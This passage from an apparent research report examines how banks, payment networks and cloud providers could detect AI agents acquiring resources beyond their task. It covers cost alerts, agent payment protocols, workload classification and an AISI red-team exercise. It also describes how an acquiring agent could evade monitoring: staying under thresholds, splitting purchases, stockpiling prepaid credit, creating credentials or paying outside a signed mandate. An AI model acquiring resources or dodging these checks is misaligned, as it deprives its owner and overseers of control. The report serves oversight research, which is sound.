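These tools detect growth by comparing a customer's usage with that customer's past behaviour, not with what the task requires. If an agent rents a spare machine in its first week and keeps it, the machine soon becomes part of the baseline. The AWS system also allows for "natural growth" to reduce false alarms, which could make it slower to react to an agent that expands gradually.

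AWS explains that a monitor that watches only an account's total will also miss a rise in spending on one service if spending on another falls by the same amount. Something similar happened at the shop in March, when a lower model bill offset the cost of the marketplace credit. Even if the shop had bought everything from one company, the $90 would have been too small to trigger the default AWS alert.

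When a cost alert does go off, it goes to the customer. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* explains how customers can mark an increase as expected and give a business reason. That is sensible for a tool meant to save customers money, but it means that an alert about an agent's spending goes to the deployer, whose description of the agent may be what is in doubt.

### Why leftovers are stronger evidence

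We might learn that the extra $850 in the $1,200 month all went on model access, or that the agent spent it on prepaid computing credit that was still unused at the end of the month.

More customers, a retry loop or a more expensive model could each explain the first version, because each would make the agent use more. None of them would leave $850 of unused credit. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the 10% of acquiring agents that reach $1,200 are split evenly between the two versions, 5% each. Bounded agents reach $1,200 in 2% of months, so suppose they do so through model use in 1.95% of months and through unused credit in 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.6 for the model bill and 100 for the unused credit.

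The same $850 is roughly forty times stronger as evidence if it is still unspent at the end of the month than if the agent has used it. I made up the inputs, as anyone would have to at present, but the direction of the result depends only on unused credit being much rarer than high consumption among bounded agents. Research on agent costs gives good reason to think that high consumption is common.

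Some leftover resources also have an innocent explanation, and later usage can help identify them. If the agent spends leftover credit on support mail over the following months, the credit was an early payment for the task. Early payment becomes a poor explanation if the balance keeps growing while the volume of mail stays the same.

### One hundred agents in a million

If one agent in 10,000 is acquiring resources, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the chance that the shop's agent is one of them to only about 1%. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a company screens all its customers.

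Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 agents are acquiring resources, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are true. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many agents are acquiring resources or has published error rates for a detector of this kind.

| Wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
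|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Catching more of the acquiring agents barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a detector caught all 100 but still wrongly flagged 1% of the other agents, only 1.0% of its flags would be correct. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion-detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

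The base rate, the share of agents acquiring resources, matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million agents were doing so, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 48% of its alerts would be true. Nobody knows the actual base rate, so we can't tell whether this detector would be nearly useless or quite good.

The period over which a false-positive rate is measured also matters. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of bounded agents each month, and the errors are independent from month to month, it will wrongly flag about 11% of them at least once in a year. A 1% false-positive rate therefore means little unless the report states what the percentage is of and what period it covers.

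A company could require two separate alerts before it acts. If each alert caught 90% of acquiring agents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and the two were independent, both would go off for 81 acquiring agents and about 100 bounded ones. The true share would be 45%, almost as high as that of the best detector in the table. But alerts about one agent are rarely independent. A retry loop raises the number of requests, the model bill and the card payment together, so three companies could each report the same accident.

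Another option is to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. If the shop waited a month, a retry loop would probably be gone, because the owner would see the bill and fix it. Higher spending caused by a lasting rise in customers would continue, and an agent that was acquiring resources would have another month to do so.

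The proportion of false alerts a company can tolerate depends on what happens to the owners of the flagged accounts. If only 0.9% of alerts are correct, the company has to investigate about 112 alerts for each acquiring agent it finds. At that rate, it might be worth sending each owner an automatic message asking "Did you mean to buy this?", but freezing 112 accounts to stop one agent would be much harder to defend.

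### Where the comparison fails

A likelihood ratio is informative only if the bounded explanation makes some purchases unlikely. If the task is "Answer the support mail for at most $400, with one cloud account", a year's reservation of graphics chips is very surprising. But a growing business might want the chips, a second account and a cash reserve, so if the task is "Help the business grow", a bounded agent could plausibly make almost any purchase, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. A very generous spending limit makes the excess ratio similarly uninformative. Smékal's results suggest that a vague task may also raise innocent spending, because agents with less detailed instructions cost more.

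An agent can also acquire resources within its budget. In an ordinary month, the shop has $50 left unspent. If the agent put that $50 into prepaid credit every month, it would hold $600 in credit after a year without spending more than $400 in any month. Only a record of the credit balance would show the buildup.

For the same reason, a clean record can be weaker evidence than it looks. With the detector in the example, an acquiring agent triggers no alert 10% of the time and a bounded agent 99% of the time, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability of acquisition from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000. But this holds only if acquiring agents don't adapt. If an agent with open-ended goals knows the alert threshold and stays below it, its record will look as clean as a bounded agent's, and the absence of an alert will be almost no evidence against acquisition. Splitting purchases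 between companies would make it even easier to stay below each company's threshold.

Some resources never appear as spending. An agent might earn money and keep it in a wallet outside the shop's accounts, open a free trial, or use somebody else's key. ROME's mining and the theft of METR's free credits are real examples. A cloud provider can measure some of this use even when nobody pays for it. Google Cloud's anomaly tool, for example, prices usage before deducting promotional credits, so a surge on free credits could still set off an alert even though the customer's bank would have no payment to examine.

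## What can payment companies see when an agent pays?

In March the shop's agent bought $90 of prepaid credit on a compute marketplace. The purchase was within the owner's $400 limit, but the agent didn't need it to answer support mail. If the agent paid with the shop's ordinary business card, at least four companies would have handled the payment, and only the marketplace would have needed to know what it was for.

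### Following the $90

In a card payment, the seller first asks the buyer's bank for approval, which takes seconds. The banks move the money later, usually within a few days.

1. The agent types the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address into the marketplace's checkout page.
2. The marketplace records the item ("prepaid credit, $90") and the customer account, and usually the buyer's IP address and browser details. It sends the card details and the amount to its payment processor.
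3. The processor adds the marketplace's identity and a four-digit code for its line of business. It passes the request to the card network, either directly or through the marketplace's bank.
4. The network works out from the card number which bank issued the card and forwards the request there, often with a fraud score.
5. The issuer receives the card number, amount, currency, time, seller's name and location, line-of-business code, and an indication that the sale took place online. It checks the account, runs its own fraud model, and approves or declines.
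6. The marketplace claims the money through its processor. The network calculates what the banks owe one another, the issuer pays, and the marketplace receives $90 minus fees.

The description of the item usually stays with the marketplace. Some business cards let merchants send a line for each item, but many merchants don't. Without those lines, the issuer's record would look the same if the agent had spent the $90 renting a machine by the hour, so the issuer can't tell leftover credit from ordinary consumption.

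An agent can also pay without holding the card number. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a service, first released as a pilot, in which the customer enrols a card and Visa replaces its number with a substitute called a token. When the customer asks for a purchase, the agent must send Visa a description of the purchase, an amount above which Visa should decline, and an expiry time. It can also name a preferred merchant. Visa returns an instruction number, which the agent later uses to fetch the token and pay. After paying, the agent sends Visa a confirmation.

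This gives Visa a description of what the customer wanted before the agent bought anything, which the ordinary record lacks. One of the guide's sample requests is for a list of school supplies costing under $100 in total. Software can easily check a price against $100, but deciding whether computing credit belongs under a description such as "things the support desk needs" takes judgement. The customer also picks the product from the agent's suggestions, so this process suits assisted shopping better than an agent left alone with a card for a month.

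### Telling the seller and the bank that an agent is buying

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent identify itself to a merchant. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its request, which the merchant checks with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from that agent and that nobody changed it on the way. Merchants look the agent up in Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

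Visa lists three kinds of information that the request can carry: the agent's intent to look at or buy a specific product, data on whether the merchant already knows the customer, and optional payment details. The list doesn't include spending limits. The protocol doesn't move money. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol TAP Explained* describes it as an identity layer in front of whatever payment system the merchant uses. So the marketplace would learn that an agent was buying, but the shop's bank wouldn't learn this from the signature alone.

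Visa has a separate plan for the banks. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) describes changes to Visa's network that give agent purchases their own transaction identifiers, and tokens that each work for only one authorised agent. Lobo, a risk officer at Visa, also writes that the network checks each agent purchase against limits the consumer has set.

Mastercard's Agent Pay similarly gives agents tokens that stand in for a card and limit what the agent may do. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains, that the card network still authorises each payment separately. They regard this as a drawback for agents that make many tiny purchases. Separate authorisation is useful to anyone examining the records, because each payment leaves its own entry at the bank.

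OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. In the launch version, the merchant receives the order and the buyer's details through ChatGPT, and Stripe issues a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. The merchant therefore knows who the buyer is and that they used an agent.

These schemes were still new in 2026. Suresh, who leads work in this area at the payment processor Worldpay, reports in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that Visa launched a single connection point for agent platforms in April, as a pilot with a few partners, and that some processors had already built in Mastercard's framework. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, had only set up a task force to study how those standards could support agents.

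### A limit that software can check

Of these schemes, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most explicit about what the owner has allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy things while its owner is away. The owner first signs an "open" payment mandate, which sets limits but doesn't specify a purchase. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key and presents both mandates. The company that supplies the payment credential then checks the closed mandate against the open one, as does the card network if the payment involves one.

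AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that the owner can set, including permitted payees, permitted cards or accounts, an amount range for each payment, a date window, a rule for repeat use, and a total budget.

Suppose the shop owner signs a mandate for March that allows repeated payments, within a total budget of $400, to three payees: the cloud provider, the seller of model access and the help-desk company. The ordinary bills for March come to $290. If the agent then tries to spend $90 at the marketplace, the total would be $380, which is within the budget. The credential supplier still has to refuse the purchase, because the marketplace isn't one of the listed payees.

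In the original version of this story, no outside company knew that the shop's agent was supposed to have only one cloud account. The mandate doesn't state this rule either, but its list of payees has much the same effect. The list records part of the stated task in a form that software can compare with a purchase, without asking anyone what the agent is for. An attempt to pay someone outside a list the owner signed is also stronger evidence than an unfamiliar seller on a card statement, because it is presumably much rarer among agents that are only answering mail.

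The owner may not learn of the refusal. AP2 requires the credential supplier to send an error receipt to the agent, so the owner might hear about the attempt only if the agent reports it or the supplier chooses to.

AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. The agent drafts the mandate, but the owner has to approve it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model. Ordinary software also has to carry out the checks. AP2 also allows a weaker option, in which companies accept a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the owner's. The record then depends on that provider's assurance that the owner agreed.

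Banks would also see from a mandate that an agent was involved. In an earlier version of AP2, according to PayPal, the payment mandate travels with the authorisation request and shows the issuer whether a person was present. In version 0.2, the agent's signature on the closed mandate shows that the agent, not the owner, approved the particular purchase. Neither identifies the agent to the bank. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* notes that AP2 leaves verifying an agent's identity to schemes such as Visa's.

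### What the mandate leaves out

A payment mandate identifies the order only by a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed description of the order, and has no field for the items or the purpose of the purchase. Anyone who later obtains the description can recompute the code and confirm that the description belongs to this payment, but nobody can work out the items from the code alone. AP2 requires the merchant to use a type of signature that contains a random element, so that nobody can discover the items by computing codes for likely orders and looking for a match.

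The items are in a separate checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant. In a dispute, the parties can combine the two mandates to see the full purchase. Otherwise, the bank has the payee and the amount, and the marketplace has the order. The specification says an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves the details out of the current version.

The bank may not see all the limits either. To protect the user's privacy, the agent must show each company only the parts of the open mandate that the company needs for its check. When the shop pays its cloud provider, the bank can confirm that the provider is on the list without learning who else is. The bank would have only parts of the mandate from which to reconstruct the shop's stated task.

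An AP2 budget counts only the payments made under one mandate, so an agent with two $400 mandates can spend $800 without breaking either limit. Choosing "monthly" in the rule for repeat use spaces the payments a month apart but doesn't reset the budget, so the owner would need a new mandate for another month's budget. Checking a payment against the budget also requires somebody to add up every earlier payment, which could be difficult if the mandate allows cards from two banks and each bank sees only the payments on its own cards.

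Limits for each seller are weaker still. The payments company Dakota warns developers in its documentation that when each payee has its own budget, every new payee adds another budget. With a limit of $100 per payee, adding a sixth payee raises the possible total from $500 to $600 without anyone raising a limit. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

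The largest gap is probably that an agent may have other ways to pay. If the shop's agent also has the plain card number, it can go back to the marketplace after the refusal and pay with that. The bank then sees a $90 card payment with no mandate attached, just as it did before. An agent might also hand the purchase to another agent, which AP2's current specification does not cover.

All of this assumes the owner wrote a narrow mandate. An owner annoyed by refusals might sign one for $5,000 with no list of payees, which would be as uninformative as any other generous limit.

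### Wallets and public ledgers

On most blockchains, anyone can look up the amount of a payment and the addresses that sent and received it, but the ledger doesn't identify the people behind those addresses. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that people can usually be identified where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary financial system, such as at an exchange that checks its customers' identities or a company that holds their keys. Issuers of stablecoins can also freeze tokens at a given address. Users can avoid many of these controls by choosing exchanges with lax checks or by sending funds through a mixer, a service that obscures their origin.

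The ledger also doesn't show whether a person or an agent made a payment. Marino and Juels mention an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that meant to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent sent $100,000 to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Both payments would look valid on the ledger, which doesn't record what the agent or its owner intended. The OpenAI model that paid a fee from a stranger's wallet also left an ordinary entry. If there had been a signed limit of $200 per payment, anyone who checked the first two payments against it would have seen that they exceeded it.

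x402 is an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works. An agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with a price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment or proof of payment attached, and the site delivers the data. An intermediary called a facilitator may submit the payment to the blockchain on the agent's behalf. The exchange ties the payment to a request, a price and an address. It doesn't tie the payment to the owner's purpose, and Zhang and colleagues list this weak link to intent among the main problems with agent payments on blockchains.

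A public ledger may also omit individual purchases. In some designs, the parties exchange signed promises to pay privately and settle the total later in a single blockchain transaction. A thousand one-cent payments would then appear as one $10 transfer. A researcher with a copy of the ledger would see less detail than a bank sees on a card statement, although the sellers would still have their own records.

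Some wallets have limits built into their code, including caps on total spending. If all of an agent's money is in one such wallet, the cap covers everything it spends, which a single AP2 mandate can't guarantee. But the agent may be able to create a second wallet in moments without giving a name, and the cap wouldn't cover any money it got into that wallet.

The table compares what the records show in each case.

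| Payment method | That an agent paid? | For whom? | Within what limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number typed into a website | No | The cardholder | Only the card's own limits |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, to the merchant | Partly: whether the merchant knows the customer | Not in the signed request |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes, through the agent's token | The cardholder | Those attached to the token |
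| AP2 | Yes, when the agent signs the purchase | The holder of the card or account | Payees, amounts, dates and budget, if the owner set them |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes, to the merchant | The buyer named in the order | One seller, an amount and an expiry time |
| x402 | Not on the ledger | An address without a name | None on the ledger, unless the wallet's code sets them |

Visa's two schemes can work together, as can AP2 and x402, so one payment may leave more than one of these records.

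### How many tools can make payments

Stein counted 47 publicly available tool servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A tool server is a small program that gives an agent access to something outside itself, such as a calendar, a web browser or a wallet. All the servers in the study use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to tools.

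Stein searched for servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and used a language model to discard entries that were not working servers. This left 19,388 servers, about 8% of which could make payments. A language model also classified the servers. Six people checked its work on payment servers and agreed with 83% of its labels, which leaves room for considerable error in a category this small.

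Payment servers seem to have grown roughly in line with agent tools of every kind, since their 34-fold increase compares with about 36-fold for all tools over nearly the same period. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Stein read the descriptions of older servers in October 2025 and did not track how each one had changed. A server that began in January and gained a payment tool in the summer could have counted as a payment server from January.

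Some published servers may have no users, and Stein has download figures for only about a fifth of them. The count also misses private tools and agents that pay through an ordinary browser, as the shop's agent did, so it is better evidence of developers building ways for agents to pay than of how much agents spend. Stein also found a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency, and a bank may have no record of those payments.

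### Fraud models that expect a person

Banks and processors already use software to flag suspicious payments, but they designed much of it for payments made by people. Suresh argues that for fifteen years these systems have screened for people pretending to be somebody else, using signals such as typing speed, mouse movements and device details. An agent may not type or move a mouse, and it may well buy from a data centre at three in the morning. Merchants have also spent years building tools to block automated visitors, and these can't distinguish an authorised shopping agent from a malicious script. They may block a genuine customer's agent, or admit a thief's script if the merchant has relaxed the rules to let agents in.

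Machine-like speed is also poor evidence that an agent is acquiring resources, because it is about as likely in an agent hoarding computing credit as in one paying the help-desk bill (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A bank that flagged every payment with no sign of human involvement might find many agents, but it would learn almost nothing about which of them were taking more than they needed.

The payment networks reply that they can change the models. The separate identifiers that Lobo describes are meant to let banks apply different risk rules to agent purchases, so a bank could compare the shop's agent with other agents instead of with people. The networks have plenty of data for this. Visa says it analyses 500 data elements in each of over 200 billion transactions a year. Visa also vets the companies behind agents in a process it calls "know your agent".

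This is a reasonable answer for agents that identify themselves. But most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed don't do so by default, and an agent that types a card number into a website gets no separate identifier. The models would learn from agents that identify themselves and then have to classify those that don't. The industry may also end up with several incompatible labels. According to AP2, payment companies could not collect the same signals across all agent transactions without a common protocol.

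Better fraud models would still be designed to detect fraud rather than acquisition. They check whether the cardholder authorised the payment, and the shop owner did give the agent the card. If the owner notices the $90 charge and complains that the agent exceeded its instructions, Suresh would class this as a dispute, not fraud. The networks haven't settled who bears the loss in such cases, and Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, only distinguishes payments the customer authorised from those they didn't. If the owner never notices, the bank keeps the $90 on file as an ordinary purchase, and a model trained on past fraud would treat it as an example of normal behaviour.

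Worldpay is considering a different kind of score, which would track each agent's average order, returns and disputed payments. Suresh writes that a processor can see how the same agent behaves at all of the many merchants it serves. This could reveal a pattern that no single seller would notice, such as an agent opening accounts at six compute marketplaces in a week. But the score is meant to tell merchants whether an agent is a profitable customer, and an agent that buys a lot of prepaid credit and never returns any would probably score well.

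## What can cloud providers and compute sellers see?

Suppose the shop's agent had rented a third virtual machine from its usual cloud provider instead of buying $90 of credit on a marketplace. The bank would have seen a slightly larger payment to a familiar company, but the provider would have recorded when the machine started, its size, which credential ordered it and perhaps how busy it was.

Cloud records are much more detailed than payment records and can show which resources an agent still holds, which a card statement usually can't. But most research on interpreting them is about companies that train huge AI models on thousands of chips, while an agent may need only a few small machines and access to somebody else's model.

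### How a cloud account works

To open a cloud account, a paying customer gives a name, a billing address and usually a card. Large providers let the customer divide its usage into separate units, which Amazon calls accounts, Microsoft calls subscriptions and Google calls projects. A company might have one for its website and another for testing. Each unit has its own machines and permissions, but the charges can go on a single bill. An agent could therefore open a new unit without signing the shop up as a new customer with any provider, and the owner's limit of "one cloud account" doesn't make clear whether this is allowed.

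Software signs in with a service credential, a key with a list of permitted actions, instead of the password a person would use. If the agent's credential only lets it restart the shop's two machines, an attempt to rent a third will fail, and the provider will normally log the refusal. An owner in a hurry may instead give the agent full administrator rights, which would let it do almost anything the owner can, including create more credentials.

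Quotas limit how much an account or project can use at one time, such as the number of GPUs in one region. New customers usually start with low quotas, often zero for GPUs, and have to request increases. Providers set these low limits partly because they bill customers after usage and can't be sure new ones will pay. Many providers also give new customers free credits, which cover usage until they run out or expire.

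| What the agent does | What the provider normally records | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a virtual machine | Type, location, start time, hours billed | Nothing once it stops the machine |
| Reserves capacity for a year | Type, term, price | The rest of the year's capacity |
| Opens a project or sub-account | Name, time, credential used | The project, until somebody closes it |
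| Creates a service credential | Its permissions; the credential that created it | Another way into the account |
| Asks for a higher quota | Amount, any reason given, the decision | Permission to use more |
| Signs up as a new customer | Name, email, card, IP address | A separate account, perhaps with free credits |

Opening a project, creating a credential and raising a quota usually cost nothing, so they would not appear on a bill or bank statement. Yet each could help an agent keep running or expand later.

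The provider's log records which credential was used for each action, but not who used it. If the owner and the agent share a credential, their actions look alike in the log. Giving the agent a separate credential would mostly solve this, as long as the agent can't create or borrow another.

### Agents already create a lot of databases

On at least one cloud service, it is now normal for an AI agent to create something new in an account. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that in October 2025, agents created 80% of the new databases and 97% of the new branches on Neon, a cloud database service. Branches are working copies of a database that developers use for testing. Two years earlier, agents created 0.1% of each. Gilbane's *Databricks to acquire Neon* (2025) reports that Neon can set up a database in half a second or less, so an agent has little reason to limit how many it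 creates.

These figures cover only one product and come from the company that owns Neon, which sells tools for building agents. The company's short description of its methods doesn't explain how it distinguished agents' databases from people's. The figures also count databases rather than cloud accounts, and adding a database to an existing account is a smaller step than signing up with a new company. They still show how quickly a once unusual event can become routine.

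Suppose that 90% of acquiring agents and 80% of bounded agents on such a service create at least one database in a given month. With these invented percentages, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so a new database would give the provider almost no evidence that an agent is acquiring resources.

How long a new resource lasts is more informative. An agent that creates 200 branches in a month and deletes them all keeps none of them. If it keeps 40 for half a year while nobody is testing anything, the provider's creation and deletion records will show how long it kept them. Developers also forget to delete branches, so 40 old ones might only reflect carelessness. A new credential that stays active after the job ends would be more worrying, because the agent could use it to get back in.

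### Inferring what a customer is computing

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies help enforce rules on the most advanced AI models. They argued that these companies could identify the type of computation (workload classification) and measure its amount (compute accounting) without reading a customer's code or data. Types of computation include training a model and running a finished one, known as inference.

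Their proposal relies mainly on data that providers already have. The table summarises their findings, which draw on providers' privacy policies and conversations with the companies.

| Data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card, IP address, device | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
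| Groups of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably by running the job less efficiently |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, at a similar cost |
| The work itself | Code and data | No | The provider doesn't normally see it |

A provider can estimate the amount of computation from its billing data:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented × share of peak speed achieved

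The last term is an assumption unless the provider measures how busy the chips are. The result is an upper limit on the compute one job could have used, because the customer may have split the time among several jobs or left the machines idle. The network layout helps narrow the estimate, because two machines that can't communicate inside the data centre are unlikely to be working closely on the same job.

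The simplest way to judge the type of computation is to look at the hardware. A customer who rents tens of thousands of connected AI chips for months is probably training a large model. Providers can judge more precisely by checking for other signs of training: chips that stay busy at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic to the outside internet. In interviews, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

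Software trained on such data had reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart. Heim and colleagues warned against relying on that number because the researchers who measured it had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and real customers vary more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

They also suggested asking customers to declare how they intend to use the hardware, and checking the declaration against their actual usage. This comes closer to what an outsider would need for the shop's agent, because a usage record alone doesn't include the stated task.

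### What later tests found

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) described finding robust indicators for workload classification as work still to be done. Several groups reported tests in 2026.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the test closest to what a cloud provider could do. The researchers took nine basic readings from GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their software was 98.2% accurate at judging whether a job was training a model, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that weren't. At that rate, 10,000 non-training jobs would produce about 306 false alarms. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the training.

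In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. They could distinguish training, inference and ordinary computing with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for AI models that were new to their software. All the recordings came from one chip, so the method may work less well on others.

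They use a physical probe because a data centre's operator could fake the readings from its own chips. That risk matters to a government inspecting an AI company, but it matters less for the shop, which only rents its machines. The cloud provider controls the hardware and is itself the outside observer.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from the power use of a whole facility. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations where nobody tried to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But because it detects the rhythm, other repetitive work can trigger it too. The rhythm almost disappears on a single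 chip, where the researchers measured it at about 0.4% of the power draw.

Power draw is a poor guide to the amount of computation. The energy an operation uses depends on how the chip carries it out, so a small job that uses more energy per operation can draw as much power as a large job that uses less. In the worst case that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the hidden computation that a power reading couldn't rule out exceeded the machine's entire capacity for the declared kind of work. A cloud provider also knows from its own bills how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

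### The shop beside a training run

Heim and colleagues had very large customers in mind. Their example was a US reporting rule, since repealed, for training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They estimated that reaching this threshold would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours.

The shop's two virtual machines have no GPUs, so they use no GPU-hours. If the agent spent $90 renting one GPU at, say, $3 an hour, it would use 30 GPU-hours, about four million times fewer than the training run.

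| | Large training run | The shop in an ordinary month | The shop if the agent rents a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | About 60,000 AI chips | Two small virtual machines | The same, plus one GPU |
| GPU-hours | About 130 million | 0 | 30 |
| Activity | Fairly constant | Varies with the mail | Depends on what the agent runs |
| Traffic with the outside internet | Little | Frequent, to the model seller and the help desk | Depends on what the agent runs |

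Training and inference also differ in their electricity use. Training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, whereas power use during inference varies unpredictably, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

Besides scale, another problem is that most of these methods try to detect whether a customer is training a model, and an agent that is acquiring computing capacity may not be training one. It might rent a GPU to run a copy of a freely available model, which is inference, or leave the GPU idle in case it needs it later. Even a perfect classifier would label the first case as inference, as it would the workloads of many honest businesses.

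Heim and colleagues' proposal would probably exclude the shop anyway. It first filters jobs by scale and ignores the vast majority of customers' jobs, which protects their privacy and keeps the cost down. Lowering the threshold far enough to include a $90 purchase would include almost everyone who rents a GPU.

Simpler comparisons using the same data are more promising. A provider can easily see when an account rents its first GPU. It can also distinguish machines a customer rents as needed, which it may bill by the second or hour, from capacity reserved for days or months, so it could separate current use from future capacity.

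Measurements of how busy a machine is would also help. If the agent rents a third machine for all of March and it is busy for 3% of the 744 hours, the shop has paid for about 722 idle hours. This is weak evidence of acquisition, because people often rent machines that are too large or forget to turn them off. The evidence would be stronger if the provider knew that the owner had limited the agent to two machines.

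### What providers already look for

Cloud providers already have reasons unrelated to AI agents to care about unusual accounts. According to Heim and colleagues, they use customer records to detect fraud, abuse and security problems, and they exchange some information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Four kinds of problem overlap with what an AI agent might do to acquire resources.

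The first is cryptocurrency mining, which tends to keep chips busy for long periods and connect to known mining services. A provider may notice it from network traffic alone, as happened with ROME. Mining is also measurably different from AI work. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs in their tests and cite earlier research that used hardware readings to find hidden mining. An agent that mined on the shop's account would have a fair chance of setting off an alarm, but most ways of acquiring resources don't involve mining.

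Providers also look for stolen credentials. A key is suspicious if it has always been used from one city and is suddenly used to rent machines from another continent. Some providers also search public code for keys that customers have published by accident. Neither check would catch an agent that uses its own key from its usual machine.

Abuse of free trials is closer to resource acquisition, since the abuser opens several accounts to collect the credits on each. Providers can ask for a card or phone number at sign-up and look for new accounts that share one or come from the same device. If the shop's agent opened five trial accounts with the shop's card, this check might well link them, but it could also link five honest employees who were each trying out the service. Accounts with nothing obvious in common are harder to link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*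 (2025) assumes that jobs from many apparently separate cloud customers could all belong to one actor.

Sudden increases in cost are the last of the four. The alerts described earlier go to customers, but providers also have reason to watch for large bills, because the customer may not pay. That risk disappears when an agent buys prepaid credit. The marketplace that sold the shop's agent $90 of credit already has the money and loses nothing if the credit goes unused.

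These checks protect the provider or the customer from a loss. They could catch an agent that steals, mines cryptocurrency or cheats on free trials. An agent that rents one spare machine with valid permission and pays on time gives the provider no such reason to investigate.

### Agents inside a government cloud account

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned what its own alarms would detect by running agents in a copy of its research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. The platform ran on Amazon's cloud, and the copy had the same defences as the real one.

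AISI's staff used several AI models in three ways. They had a coding agent review the platform's source code, let autonomous agents explore the running system, and had a security researcher work with a model step by step. The autonomous agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, and their task was to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't be able to read.

The exercise uncovered a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The attack took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, about what the shop's agent spent on model access in March. A serious breach can cost so little that it would be unlikely to set off any spending alarm.

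A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on the machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on credentials.

The result shows that the choice of monitoring system can matter a great deal, but not what Amazon would have noticed, because AISI was the customer and both systems were part of its own defences. The result also doesn't include the share of the activity that the advanced system caught, or its false alarm rate in normal use.

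The agents were also looking for access rather than resources. Trying one credential after another produces a trail of odd requests. If the shop's agent already has permission to rent machines, it can rent a third with a single valid request, and even the advanced system would have much less to react to.

### Sellers of model access

In an ordinary month, $260 of the shop's $350 pays for access to a language model. The model runs on hardware the seller owns or rents, so that computation never appears among the shop's machine-hours. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they add that the same measures could be useful there.

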